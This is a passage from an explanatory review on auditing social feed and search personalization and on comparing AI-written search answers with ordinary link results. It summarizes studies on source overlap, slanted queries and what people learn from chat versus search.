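Even without drift, the chronological feed can be heavily biased toward frequent posters. Duskin and colleagues cite a finding that the most active quarter of Twitter's users write 97 percent of its posts. On average, then, someone in that quarter posts 97 times as often as someone outside it.

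This bias can magnify drift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day, then adds three activists who each post 20 times a day. The activists are 3 percent of the follow list but write 60 of the 260 daily posts, or 23 percent of the feed. This may help explain how a modest change in follow lists on X could accompany a large change in chronological feeds.

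An auditor can test for this by drawing a followed account at random and then drawing one of its recent posts. Under that rule, the three activists would supply about 3 percent of the posts. The rule is also biased, since it gives someone who posts once a month as much space as a newspaper. But comparing the resulting feed with the chronological one shows how much of a feed's makeup comes from posting frequency alone.

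Chronological order also rewards accounts that post more just to stay near the top. Ranking can correct for that, but it is unclear whether Twitter's ranking did. Duskin and colleagues summarize one audit that found more varied sources in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one, and another that found the ranked timeline distributed exposure less equally among the accounts a user followed.

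Popularity lists bring engagement back into the baseline. TikTok uses such a list for the non-profiled option that EU law requires. Suppose that 2 percent of viewers like each of two videos, but the personalized ranker has shown one to 100,000 people and the other to 10,000. The first has 2,000 likes and the second 200, so a most-liked list puts the first far ahead even though viewers liked both at the same rate. Dividing likes by views would rank them equally, but it would not remove the ranker's influence entirely, because a personalized ranker tends to show each video to the people most likely to enjoy it.

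### Remedies

The cleanest remedy is a random group of users who have never had a ranked feed, such as Twitter's control group. Their follow lists show what other users' lists might have looked like without ranking. The platform would also have to turn off account suggestions for them, which Twitter did not do. Volunteers who prefer date order are a poor substitute, and the option can be hard to find on X. A reporter for PiunikaWeb (2026) found the option missing on an Android phone in February.

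Saved follow lists are cheaper, and outside researchers can use them. An auditor records whom each participant follows at the start and later builds a chronological feed from those accounts' current posts. In the first invented example, conservative posts would make up 15 percent of the feed from the saved list, 24 percent of the feed from the current list and 27 percent of the ranked feed. The auditor could then see both the drift from 15 to 24 percent and the remaining gap between 24 and 27. The comparison should use current posts because an election might raise the share of political posts in every feed.

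But people also follow new accounts for reasons unrelated to ranking. If similar users without a ranked feed moved from 15 to 18 percent over the same months, ranking would account for only 6 of the 9 points of drift. A saved list therefore works best with random assignment, as in the experiment on X. The list also can't show drift from before the auditor saved it, which could be most of the total for someone who has used a ranked feed for years.

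A fresh account's follow list hasn't been changed by earlier drift, but it doesn't reflect a real user's interests. Researchers choose whom the account follows first, and the Twitter audit suggests that those choices can matter a great deal. Fresh accounts are best used to show how quickly a follow list changes once suggestions are accepted.

All three methods still include posts that people wrote to rank well. They also include reposts of what friends found in their own ranked feeds, although an auditor can leave reposts out. Detecting a change in what people write requires a source outside the platform. For example, an auditor could compare the stories a newspaper posts on X with everything it published that day. That would show whether the paper chooses angrier stories for X, but not whether it has started writing angrier stories for all its readers.

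Since each baseline fails in a different way, it makes sense to report several. For accounts that began with a Republican candidate, Twitter's suggestions lowered the share of right-leaning follows by 23 points compared with real followers and by 59 points compared with accounts that followed retweets. Both comparisons show a decrease, which makes the direction of the effect more credible, but the two figures are too far apart to support a single estimate of its size.

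## Search results compared with logged-out pages and plain links

Search is easier to audit than a social feed in one respect, because the auditor can hold the query fixed. Two people can enter the same query at the same moment, and their results don't depend on whom they follow. The usual baseline is the page the search engine returns to an unidentified user. For an AI-written answer, the baseline is the ordinary page of links.

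A casual comparison can still mislead. Eli Pariser reported that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests while others got travel agencies. Personalization could explain the difference, but so could noise or when and where people searched.

### One test account and two controls

Hannák and colleagues, who first published their method in 2013, designed it to rule out these other explanations.

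1. A test account and two identical control accounts submit the same query at the same moment.
2. All three requests go to the same data center and come from the same small block of internet addresses, so that they appear to come from one place.
3. The accounts wait 11 minutes between queries to avoid carry-over from the previous search. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then at once for "urban outfitters," Google listed the clothing chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston.
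4. The auditor compares the test page with a control page, position by position, and then compares the two control pages with each other.

The last step gives the amount of personalization:

personalization = (test differs from control) − (control differs from control)

Suppose the test page differs from a control page in 17 percent of positions, and the two control pages differ in 5 percent. Personalization then accounts for 12 percentage points, and the other 5 are the noise floor.

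Hannák and colleagues applied this to 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers each ran 80 searches, with fresh accounts as controls. Personalization affected 11.7 percent of results on Google and 15.8 percent on Bing. These figures count positions, so when one new link near the top of a page pushes the links below it down a place, each of them counts as a difference. Users may therefore have gained or lost fewer links than the percentages suggest. This may also partly explain why the bottom of the page differed more than the top.

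The amount of personalization varied widely by query. On Google, the most personalized searches included store names such as "gap" and "home depot," along with "greece" and "human rights." On Bing, they included "job creation," "tax cuts" and "abortion," while "gap" was among the least personalized. Results for factual and health questions such as "what is gout" hardly changed from person to person.

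To find the causes, the researchers created accounts that differed in only one respect and had them run 120 queries a day.

| What differed | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in or not | Same links, slightly different order | Different links and order |
| US state of the internet address | Slightly different links (Jaccard index 0.91) | Slightly different links (0.87) |
| Browser, operating system, age or gender | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
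| A month of invented searches and clicks | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |

In one test, each account searched for news 24 times a day and clicked only on links to a single outlet, such as Fox News. After 30 days, neither search engine ranked that outlet noticeably higher for the account.

Location largely explains why real users got personalized results when invented histories had no effect. The real users' searches all reached Google from one internet address, but Google still returned shops in other places, presumably because it had other information about where the users were. Real accounts also had years of history, so a month of invented activity can't rule out slower effects.

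### Ordinary and private browser windows

*Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) used a simpler control, an incognito window. The researchers recruited 187 Americans in the weeks around Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. A browser extension ran political searches simultaneously in an ordinary window and an incognito window, which withheld the user's cookies. The researchers defined personalization as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two results pages.

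The study describes the personalization it found as relatively low. Personalization was 19.3 percent higher for people logged in to a Google account, and it did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Searches that began with "republican," "moderate" or "China" were the most personalized. Personalization also changed over time and was 37.6 percent higher on January 20 than on February 17.

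With only one control window, these measurements include noise. The comparison between logged-in and logged-out users should still hold, because noise affects both groups. The January peak is less certain, because news pages change quickly during a major event and two identical searches might have differed more than usual that day. The two windows also shared an internet address, which removes most of the effect of location, the main source of personalization that Hannák and colleagues saw on Google.

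*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) used data from the same participants and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans tended to share them on Twitter. It found little evidence of filter bubbles. However, links near the bottom of the page leaned further left than links near the top, so Google's ranking moved the average to the right when higher positions counted for more. A comparison of logged-in and logged-out pages would miss a tilt like this if it affected everyone.

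An audit that gives everyone the same query also won't detect differences that arise because search engines influence what people type. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson collected Google's autocomplete suggestions for each of their starting terms. All participants saw the same four suggestions for "2017 US President," but across the sample there were 69 different suggestions for "China." Two people who accept different suggestions see different pages, even when Google returns the same results to everyone for each query.

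### What Google showed and what people chose

Even a large difference between two people's search results might matter less than what each of them clicks. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) measured both during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens, and the researchers also recorded which results they clicked and what they visited elsewhere on the web.

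Scores for news sites range from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The table gives the gap in scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| News sites that people | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

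In 2020, the gap in what people saw was about the same as the gap between the scores of *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Differences in people's queries and demographics largely explained it. Strong Republicans followed more right-leaning links than independents did, even after the researchers accounted for people's queries. Strong Democrats showed no comparable difference.

Unreliable news followed a similar pattern in 2020. It appeared on 0.72 percent of the results pages people saw but made up 2.03 percent of the news they followed from Google. A page counted if it had just one link to an unreliable site, so the first figure is a high estimate of exposure.

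*Nature* published the study in 2023 with the same conclusion and slightly smaller samples, which Northeastern University gives as 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020. The study is good evidence that Google's link results did not show opposing American partisans very different news. The gap of 0.062 or less already includes the effects of personalization, location and the searchers' own wording, so personalization could have had a large effect only if something else offset it.

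The researchers compared users' results with each other rather than with an unranked pool, so the study does not show that the results were balanced. The scores apply to whole sites, so different articles from the same newspaper would get identical scores. The data cover only the first page of results on desktop computers.

### Evidence of larger differences

Most of these measurements concern American users and politics. *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) audited Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo on the Israel-Palestine conflict and found larger differences. The study placed bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York, and added local browser languages and browsing histories in stages. Each history consisted of 20 local news pages about either the conflict or unrelated subjects such as health and sport.

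Results varied more for queries about the conflict than for general queries such as "how to tie a tie," and location had an especially strong influence. Damião and colleagues call such differences "customization" and reserve "personalization" for changes that reflect a particular user's tastes and profile. The distinction is useful when choosing a baseline, because logged-out pages in Israel and Saudi Arabia both lack a user profile but are not interchangeable.

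In the same study, browsing history also affected results on Google and DuckDuckGo, although both companies say they don't use it in this way. Yahoo, which says it does, showed the smallest effect. The DuckDuckGo result contradicts Hannák and colleagues, who found no noticeable personalization there about a decade earlier. The test of browsing history used only ten queries, so it needs repeating. Until then, an auditor who wants to use DuckDuckGo as an unpersonalized baseline should first run the same search there from several different profiles.

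Google has also begun to personalize its AI answers much more openly. In January 2026 it started letting people connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, its conversational search (Bloomberg, *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email*, 2026). Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* gives the example of someone planning a family trip. AI Mode can find the hotel booking in the person's email and ice-cream selfies in their photos, then suggest an ice-cream parlor. The older finding that personalization affects about a tenth of results can't be used to predict what people who opt in to this feature will see.

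### AI answers and the links beside them

When an AI system gives a written answer, the simplest check is to compare the sources it cites with the links that an ordinary search returns. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues did this for 11,500 queries in December 2025. They collected Google's links, its AI Overviews and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model, with web search enabled. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5 percent of a representative set of real users' queries. They were much more common for detailed questions than for shopping searches.

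The researchers also ran a sample of 100 queries twice to measure the noise floor, and compared Google's links with Bing's for those queries. A score of 1 in the table means the two lists of sources are identical.

| Lists compared | Jaccard index | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Google links, two runs | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AI Overview, two runs | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 | 0.52 |
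| AI Overview and Google links | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and Google links | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Google links and Bing links | – | 0.14 |

An AI Overview and the page of links each had about nine sources, so a Jaccard index of 0.18 means they shared roughly three. Two runs of the same AI Overview shared about seven, so the difference between the AI Overview and the links is much too large to be random variation between runs.

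In the last row, Google's links had less in common with Bing's than with the sources of either AI system. Even without reading any AI-written text, someone who switched from Google to Bing would have seen a bigger change in sources than someone who read the AI Overview.

To check whether their automated searches resembled what a real user sees, Grossman and colleagues also repeated the 100 queries in an author's signed-in Chrome profile. The signed-in results matched the automated ones about as closely as two automated runs in different cities matched each other. This suggests that personalization of both links and AI Overviews was small, at least for that person.

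Small changes in wording had a larger effect. Replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark lowered the overlap with the AI Overview's original sources to 0.49, compared with 0.69 for an exact repeat. For links, the overlap fell from 0.86 to 0.74. An auditor who rewords a query between the two routes could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the AI.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covered more systems, with 55,936 queries put to six AI search engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) and to Google and Bing. The researchers used private browser windows and turned off ChatGPT's memory to limit personalization. Of the websites that appeared, 37 percent came up only in AI answers, 38 percent in both kinds of search, and the remaining quarter only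 in Google or Bing.

The 37 percent figure comes from comparing the pooled results of six AI systems with those of two traditional ones. Each additional system adds websites that the others missed, so a third traditional search engine would probably have lowered the figure. Comparing individual answers avoids this problem, and the average overlap between any AI engine and either traditional one was still below 40 percent.

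AI answers cited 3.4 websites on average, compared with 7.3 on a page of links. Grok cited none in 82 percent of its answers. When an AI engine and a traditional one returned the same website, it was most often the one the traditional engine had ranked first.

Zhang and colleagues rated sources with Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that scores news sites for accuracy and political leaning. They found that the AI engines drew on a wider choice of websites than Google and Bing, but were no more credible or politically neutral. All eight engines cited sources that leaned left on average. The credibility result depends heavily on Wikipedia, which made up 32 percent of all the rated citations and scored slightly below the midpoint of the scale. An engine's rating therefore partly reflects how often it cited Wikipedia. The service also has no ratings for most other reference sites, shops or personal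 pages.

### When different sources amount to distortion

Two sets of sources can differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. In Grossman and colleagues' data, Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*. All of them block the crawler setting that permits Gemini to use their pages. Because these publishers had opted out, their absence from Gemini's sources would not by itself show a bias against established news, even if Google's links included them. Sites with this block also appeared less often as sources in AI Overviews, although the block doesn't apply there, and the researchers could not explain why.

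The sources can also differ greatly while their quality barely changes. The researchers asked what each member of the US Congress and each recent runner-up was known for. Congress.gov, the legislature's official site, appeared in AI Overviews for 47 percentage points fewer of these queries than in the links, while the Associated Press and *Politico* appeared more often. Sources with questionable credibility ratings rose only from 10.6 percent among the links to 11.4 percent in AI Overviews, though they reached 15 percent in Gemini's answers. Only about half of the sources had a rating. Whether a news report is a worse source than the official record depends on whether the reader wants a politician's voting history or an explanation of why the politician is known.

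An auditor has to read the answer and test it against a standard before calling the difference a distortion. One of Grossman and colleagues' examples fails the simplest standard, accuracy. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim. An auditor can see that this answer was wrong without a baseline, although the list of links would have helped a reader check it.

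It is harder to judge whether an answer is faithful to its sources, because someone has to compare each sentence with the page it cites. Grossman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 25 percent of the citations in AI search answers did not support the sentence they accompanied. An answer can cite the same pages as the baseline and still make claims that those pages don't support.

Balance has to be checked separately from sources. For debate questions, such as whether armies should use robots, 33.4 percent of AI Overviews opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's answers. A list of links doesn't open with a verdict, so the verdict comes from the AI's writing and comparing sources would miss it. This is distortion only by the standard that a search engine should not take sides. The case for calling it distortion is stronger if the answer omits a serious argument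 that the links contain.

An auditor could therefore list the main facts and arguments on the linked pages, mark which ones appear in the AI answer, and have people who don't know the purpose of the audit judge whether the omissions matter. This takes far more work than counting shared links, but it measures the information readers get, and many of them never reach the sources. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis that found as much as 68 percent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. Finding out what readers learn or believe as a result requires experiments with people.

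### Search pages without AI answers

Google users can still get plain links by choosing the "Web" filter or adding "-AI" to the query to remove AI Overviews, as Grossman and colleagues note, but they have to do it for each search. The filter is better for an audit. A minus sign normally tells Google to exclude pages that contain the word after it, so "-AI" could also change the links, especially in a search about AI.

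DuckDuckGo runs a separate page, noai.duckduckgo.com, with its AI features off by default. After Google announced an AI-centered redesign of its search box on May 19, 2026, DuckDuckGo said that visits to the page had more than tripled by May 28 (MacRumors, *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul*, 2026). Two days later, the company posted that visits were "still rising" (PC Gamer, *Traffic to DuckDuckGo's proudly 'No AI' search page has tripled*, 2026). DuckDuckGo also reported that US installs of its app rose by an average of 18.1 percent between May 20 and 25 compared with the previous six days (CyberInsider).

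These figures are evidence that some people will look for an AI-free page when a large search engine changes. But they come from a company that benefits from reporting them, and they are growth rates over a few days, so they don't show how many people use the page or whether they kept using it. They also don't show that anyone used it to check an AI answer, since most visitors may have wanted to avoid one.

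Using the DuckDuckGo page as a baseline for Google raises the same problem as the comparison with Bing. Switching to it removes the AI answer but also changes the search engine, so the auditor can't tell which change caused a difference. The page works better as a baseline for DuckDuckGo's own AI answers. For Google's AI answers, the closest match is a search with Google's Web filter, run at the same moment and from the same browser.

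Learned models help order ordinary links, so neither page is strictly free of AI. Google announced in 2015 that a machine-learning system called RankBrain helped rank its results, and it added the language model BERT in 2019. Results pages also contained more than links long before AI Overviews. In Robertson, Lazer and Wilson's 2017 data, answer boxes and news panels together held the top position on more than 60 percent of pages, and about two-thirds of the answer boxes had no link to a source in their title.

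### Boolean search as a repeatable route

Removing learned ranking as well requires a search whose rule the user can write down. Scholarly databases such as PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, still allow this. A researcher might search for

("public library" OR "public libraries") AND closure AND health

and sort the results by publication date. Every record that contains the required terms is in the list, every other record is out, and the date settles the order. The researcher has to choose that order, because PubMed otherwise sorts by "best match," which uses a learned model.

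The main advantage is that another person can repeat the search. A systematic review, which is meant to cover all the research on a question, lists its exact search strings and the dates they were run. A reader can enter the same string, limit it to records added by that date, and expect nearly the same list, with small differences where the database has corrected or reindexed old records. Google's links, by contrast, can differ even between two simultaneous runs of the same query.

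This makes Boolean search a useful check on an AI-written summary of research. The researcher can see which papers in the search results the summary left out, then read them to decide whether they would have changed its conclusion. Reading them is necessary because many papers that match the search terms will be irrelevant.

A Boolean search can also miss important work. The search above would miss a paper that refers only to "branch shutdowns," while a system that matches meaning might find it. Adding synonyms helps only if the searcher knows them. If an AI answer cites a relevant paper that the Boolean search missed, the baseline is incomplete, and the researcher should add the paper's terms to the search string and run it again.

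## Exploratory search with and without an AI intermediary

Omissions are hardest to spot in exploratory search, where people start learning about a subject before they can say exactly what they want. A researcher whose search misses a paper because of a synonym can fix the search after hearing about the paper, but someone surveying an unfamiliar subject may never hear about it.

The information scientist Gary Marchionini distinguished three kinds of search activity in 2006. Lookup finds a known item or fact, such as a library's opening hours. Learning involves reading and comparing sources to understand a subject, and investigation also involves analyzing and evaluating their contents. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (Guan and Wang, 2025) follows Marchionini in treating learning and investigation as the essential parts of exploratory search. Someone who can't find a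 library's opening hours knows that the search failed, but someone who asks how library closures affect a town may get a fluent answer about children's reading and have no reason to suspect that it left out research on isolation among older people.

A second route can reveal such gaps if it has different ones. Suppose an AI answer covers eight effects of library closures and a page of links covers six, with four in common. Someone who reads both learns about ten effects. The overlap also gives a rough idea of what is still missing. The links include half of the effects in the AI answer, so if the two routes selected effects independently, the links probably include about half of all the effects there are:

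estimated total = (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

Both routes would then have missed about two. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. In search, it usually underestimates the total because both routes tend to favor prominent topics, so they overlap more than independent routes would.

### Showing the searcher what the system assumes

Before chatbots became common, Tuukka Ruotsalo, Dorota Głowacka and colleagues built SciNet, a search system for scientific literature that estimates what the searcher is looking for and displays the estimate. The searcher types a query and gets a list of articles and a circular map of keywords. The keywords estimated to be most relevant appear near the center, and keywords related to each other lie in similar directions. The searcher can correct the estimate by moving a keyword inward or outward, which updates both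 the map and the articles. The system also tries some keywords whose relevance is uncertain, to avoid settling too early on one interpretation of the query.

A 2013 experiment with 30 participants compared this map and a simpler list of keywords with a conventional search interface. When people could correct the system's estimate, they completed their research tasks better and the system retrieved better information. The sample was small and the tasks were scientific, but the design directly addresses the problem of invisible omissions by showing people neighboring topics they haven't asked about. A chatbot also has to interpret what the user wants, but it usually shows only the answer.

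### Slanted questions in chat

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people seek more support for their own views in a chat than in a plain search. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt relief, or federal funding for "sanctuary cities," and then write a short essay. They randomly gave each person a plain search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents per topic, with 18 supporting the proposal, 20 opposing it and 9 neutral.

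The first two rows of the table subtract the share that went against the person's view from the share that supported it.

| Measure | Plain search | Chat | Chat with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries favoring the person's own view | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Essay sentences favoring the person's own view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Attitude shift toward the person's original side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
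| Extra agreement with a like-minded article over an opposing one (five-point scales) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chat users asked significantly more slanted questions than search users, and afterward they favored a like-minded article more strongly. The two groups' essays and stated attitudes did not differ significantly. Adding source links to the chatbot made no difference to the queries.

The effect on queries is real but modest in absolute terms, at roughly half a query per person, since participants made about three or four queries each. Search users were also selective, but later, when choosing which articles to open. They clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, so 58 percent of these clicks went to articles that agreed with them. Chat users spent 60 percent of the corresponding reading time on answers that agreed with them. Clicks and seconds aren't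 directly comparable, but comparing queries alone probably overstates how much more selective chat makes people. The search engine was also cruder than Google, since it matched words by how they sound, while the chatbot's retrieval matched meaning.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants a chatbot that either shared or opposed their view, and compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbots. The net share of supportive queries was 42.9 percent with the agreeing chatbot, 15.6 percent with the neutral one and 12.3 percent with the opposing one. In the participants' essays, the net shares of supportive sentences were 51.7, 34.8 and 15.6 percent, although the differences from the neutral group were only marginally significant. The comparison between the agreeing and opposing chatbots is the most reliable, because the neutral group came from the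 earlier experiment, and it also has the largest gaps.

### Narrow queries on either route

The searcher's own wording can narrow the results on a plain search engine as well. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When participants wrote a search term on one of six subjects, such as caffeine or nuclear energy, between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned in one direction. The lean tended to match the person's prior belief, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Few people seemed to do this deliberately. In a related study about the health effects of foods, only 8 percent said they had chosen a term to confirm what they believed.

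To find out whether such terms matter, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad." Participants in a separate study read ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) answers to the same phrases. The table shows how far apart the two groups' beliefs were afterward, in standard deviations.

| Subject | Google | ChatGPT |
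|---|---|---|
| Impact of nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT's answers usually mentioned the other side, but the phrase still influenced what readers believed. Neither route was consistently less sensitive to wording. These were separate studies, so the table can't show which route is better, but it shows that plain links don't correct for a slanted query.

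This limits what a non-personalized baseline can detect. If someone searches for "caffeine health risks" in both a logged-in and a logged-out window, the two results pages may be nearly identical and both leave out the benefits. An auditor would correctly report little personalization, but the searcher would still get a one-sided view. To reveal the omission, the non-personalized search must also use a different query.

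### Speed and errors

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) studied a task with a right answer. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Each person made five choices using either a plain search engine or a question-answering tool built on GPT-3.5. The last pair included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

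According to the later version by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), the AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 to 1.6 minutes. Accuracy on the first four pairs was similar, at 95 percent with the AI tool and 92 percent with plain search. On the last pair, accuracy was 47 percent with the AI tool and 93 percent with plain search.

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it on the last pair. None of them rephrased the question or checked a measurement after seeing it, and all 27 made the wrong choice. The 11 people who had broken the problem into four or more queries all received correct figures and chose correctly. Because the researchers picked a question that the model was likely to fail, the 47 percent figure is not an estimate of how often AI search misleads people. It does show how little protection people had when the model failed and they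 had no other way to find the answer.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues added a warning by highlighting figures that the model had generated with low confidence, and people spotted substantially more errors. But highlighting can't reveal omissions, and in exploratory search an answer with no doubtful figures might still leave out half the subject.

### What people learn

The largest body of evidence against chat comes from seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, with 10,462 participants. People risked developing shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search, even when the core facts were the same, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Melumad and Yun attribute this to the summary, which spares people the work of finding and combining sources.

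infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,501 readers rated advice without being told how its writers had done their research. The readers found advice based on AI searches less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search.

Two smaller experiments found no such disadvantage. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to use a search engine or a chatbot running gpt-5-mini. Each participant researched one of four debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and listed arguments on both sides before and after the research. Search users added an average of 2.58 new arguments and chat users 2.77. Search users scored 2.85 for critical reasoning and chat users 2.82, on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither difference was significant,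 and about two-thirds of each group kept exactly the same attitude.

The null result is imprecise, because the published standard errors imply that the true effect of chat could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more. The count also includes any argument that people hadn't listed beforehand, even if they already knew it. Chat users took 479 seconds on the task, compared with 329 for search users, so they added about 0.35 arguments per minute, compared with 0.47. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that chat users may have taken longer because chat was more engaging or because its long answers took more time to read.

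Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, had 20 students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one subject and Google for the other. The students had up to ten minutes for each subject, then wrote an essay on it, which two schoolteachers graded without knowing which tool the student had used. Prompts to ChatGPT averaged 10.5 words and Google queries 5.3, but the essays did not differ significantly in breadth or depth. Essays written after using ChatGPT scored higher on accuracy, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.6. This was the only significant difference among seven graded qualities, so it could easily be due to chance.

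Guan and Wang looked more closely at how people explore. They had five students research two subjects, urban green space and mental health, and robotics in schools, using Microsoft's Bing for one and its AI assistant, Copilot, for the other. With Bing, the students wrote shorter and less varied queries and spent more time reading pages. Those who browsed widely at first did not find a focus, while those who narrowed down early covered fewer perspectives. With Copilot, the students covered more aspects more quickly but did less sorting and labeling of what they found. Some also relied on prompts that Copilot suggested, which partly explains the wider range of questions. Five people are too few to establish a general effect, but the study suggests why broader exploration might be shallower.

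### Why the results differ

| Study | AI system | Subjects | Result with chat, compared with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 | Disputed American policies | More slanted queries; no difference in essays |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | gpt-5-mini | Familiar debates | No difference in new arguments or reasoning |
| Divekar and colleagues | ChatGPT | The internet and the power grid | No difference in breadth or depth |
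| Guan and Wang | Bing Copilot | Green space; robotics in schools | More varied prompts; less sorting of notes |

The results conflict less when queries are considered separately from what people write afterward. Chat users in the first row asked more slanted questions, but their essays were as balanced as those of search users, which fits the null results in the next two rows. This is probably because the neutral chatbot gave balanced answers to slanted questions. When the chatbot took the user's side, the essays became more one-sided too. The danger therefore seems to depend less on the chat format than on whether the system broadens the user's question or accepts its slant.

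The topic may also matter. People probably bring stronger political loyalties to health care than to school uniforms, and they already know many of the arguments about uniforms, so they have less to learn from either tool. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found no sign that the effect of chat varied among their four topics, but all four were long-running debates. People with strong prior attitudes showed less critical reasoning with both tools, so attitudes alone don't explain why chat would look worse in one study than in another.

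Newer models may give broader answers, but these experiments can't test that. The model, topics, participants and measures all changed from one study to the next, and none of them gave the same exploratory task to several generations of models. For example, 68 percent of the participants in the uniforms study lived in South Africa, while the policy study recruited only Americans.

Melumad and Yun's results are harder to reconcile with the null findings. With much larger samples, they could detect differences that a study of 194 people would miss, and shallow understanding may show in advice written for someone else when it would not show in a list of arguments. Their findings give good reason to doubt that summaries are harmless for learning, but the smaller studies suggest that any loss in a single short session on a familiar subject is unlikely to be large.

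### Prompting people to look wider

Leung and Urminsky tested a simple remedy, asking people to search again, with 130 people researching caffeine. The second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and final beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search term worked better. In a study of 431 people, it cut the gap in beliefs between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, but it required people to stop and think before every search.

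Changing the results requires less effort from the user. In one study, a search engine alternated between results for the person's own term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits." In another, with 793 people, a chatbot answered a question about age and mental ability with either the most relevant answer or a deliberately balanced one. In both studies, beliefs differed between the narrow and broad versions, and people rated the broader results just as useful and relevant. Neither study tested whether the new beliefs were more accurate. Broader results would also be a poor choice for lookup, or for a subject on which much of the additional material is false.

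*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that places a notepad and short prompts beside an AI chat without changing the AI's answers. Every few minutes, it encourages the user to open a source, ask a follow-up question, write down an independent thought or consider a neglected perspective. It checks the user's clicks, questions and notes so that it can praise users already doing these things instead of repeating the advice.

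The experiment compared this tool with the same chat and notepad without prompts. Its 146 participants researched either a social media ban for under-16s or whether students should listen to music during exams. The researchers measured the breadth of each person's questions by turning each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how far the questions lay from their average. A score of 0 would mean that all the person's questions meant essentially the same thing.

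The prompts raised the score from 0.28 to 0.34 for music, which was just statistically significant, and from 0.23 to 0.26 for social media, which was not. Singh and colleagues suggest that prompts help more when people know less about a subject and have weaker opinions. But people did not open significantly more sources, and asking wider questions doesn't guarantee that they learned what they had been missing. The prompts also made people more confident in their conclusions, and the published results don't show whether they had learned enough to justify it. Since everyone used AI chat, the experiment can't show whether a prompted chatbot does better than a page of links.

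### People with both routes

Most of these experiments give each person one tool for a given task, so they test what happens when chat replaces search, rather than when people use one to check the other. Research on everyday use has a similar gap. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier work relies on controlled experiments or data from a single platform, and that little is known about how AI models change people's use of the wider web.

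Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let people use both a chatbot's answers and any other source. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second for plant diversity, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

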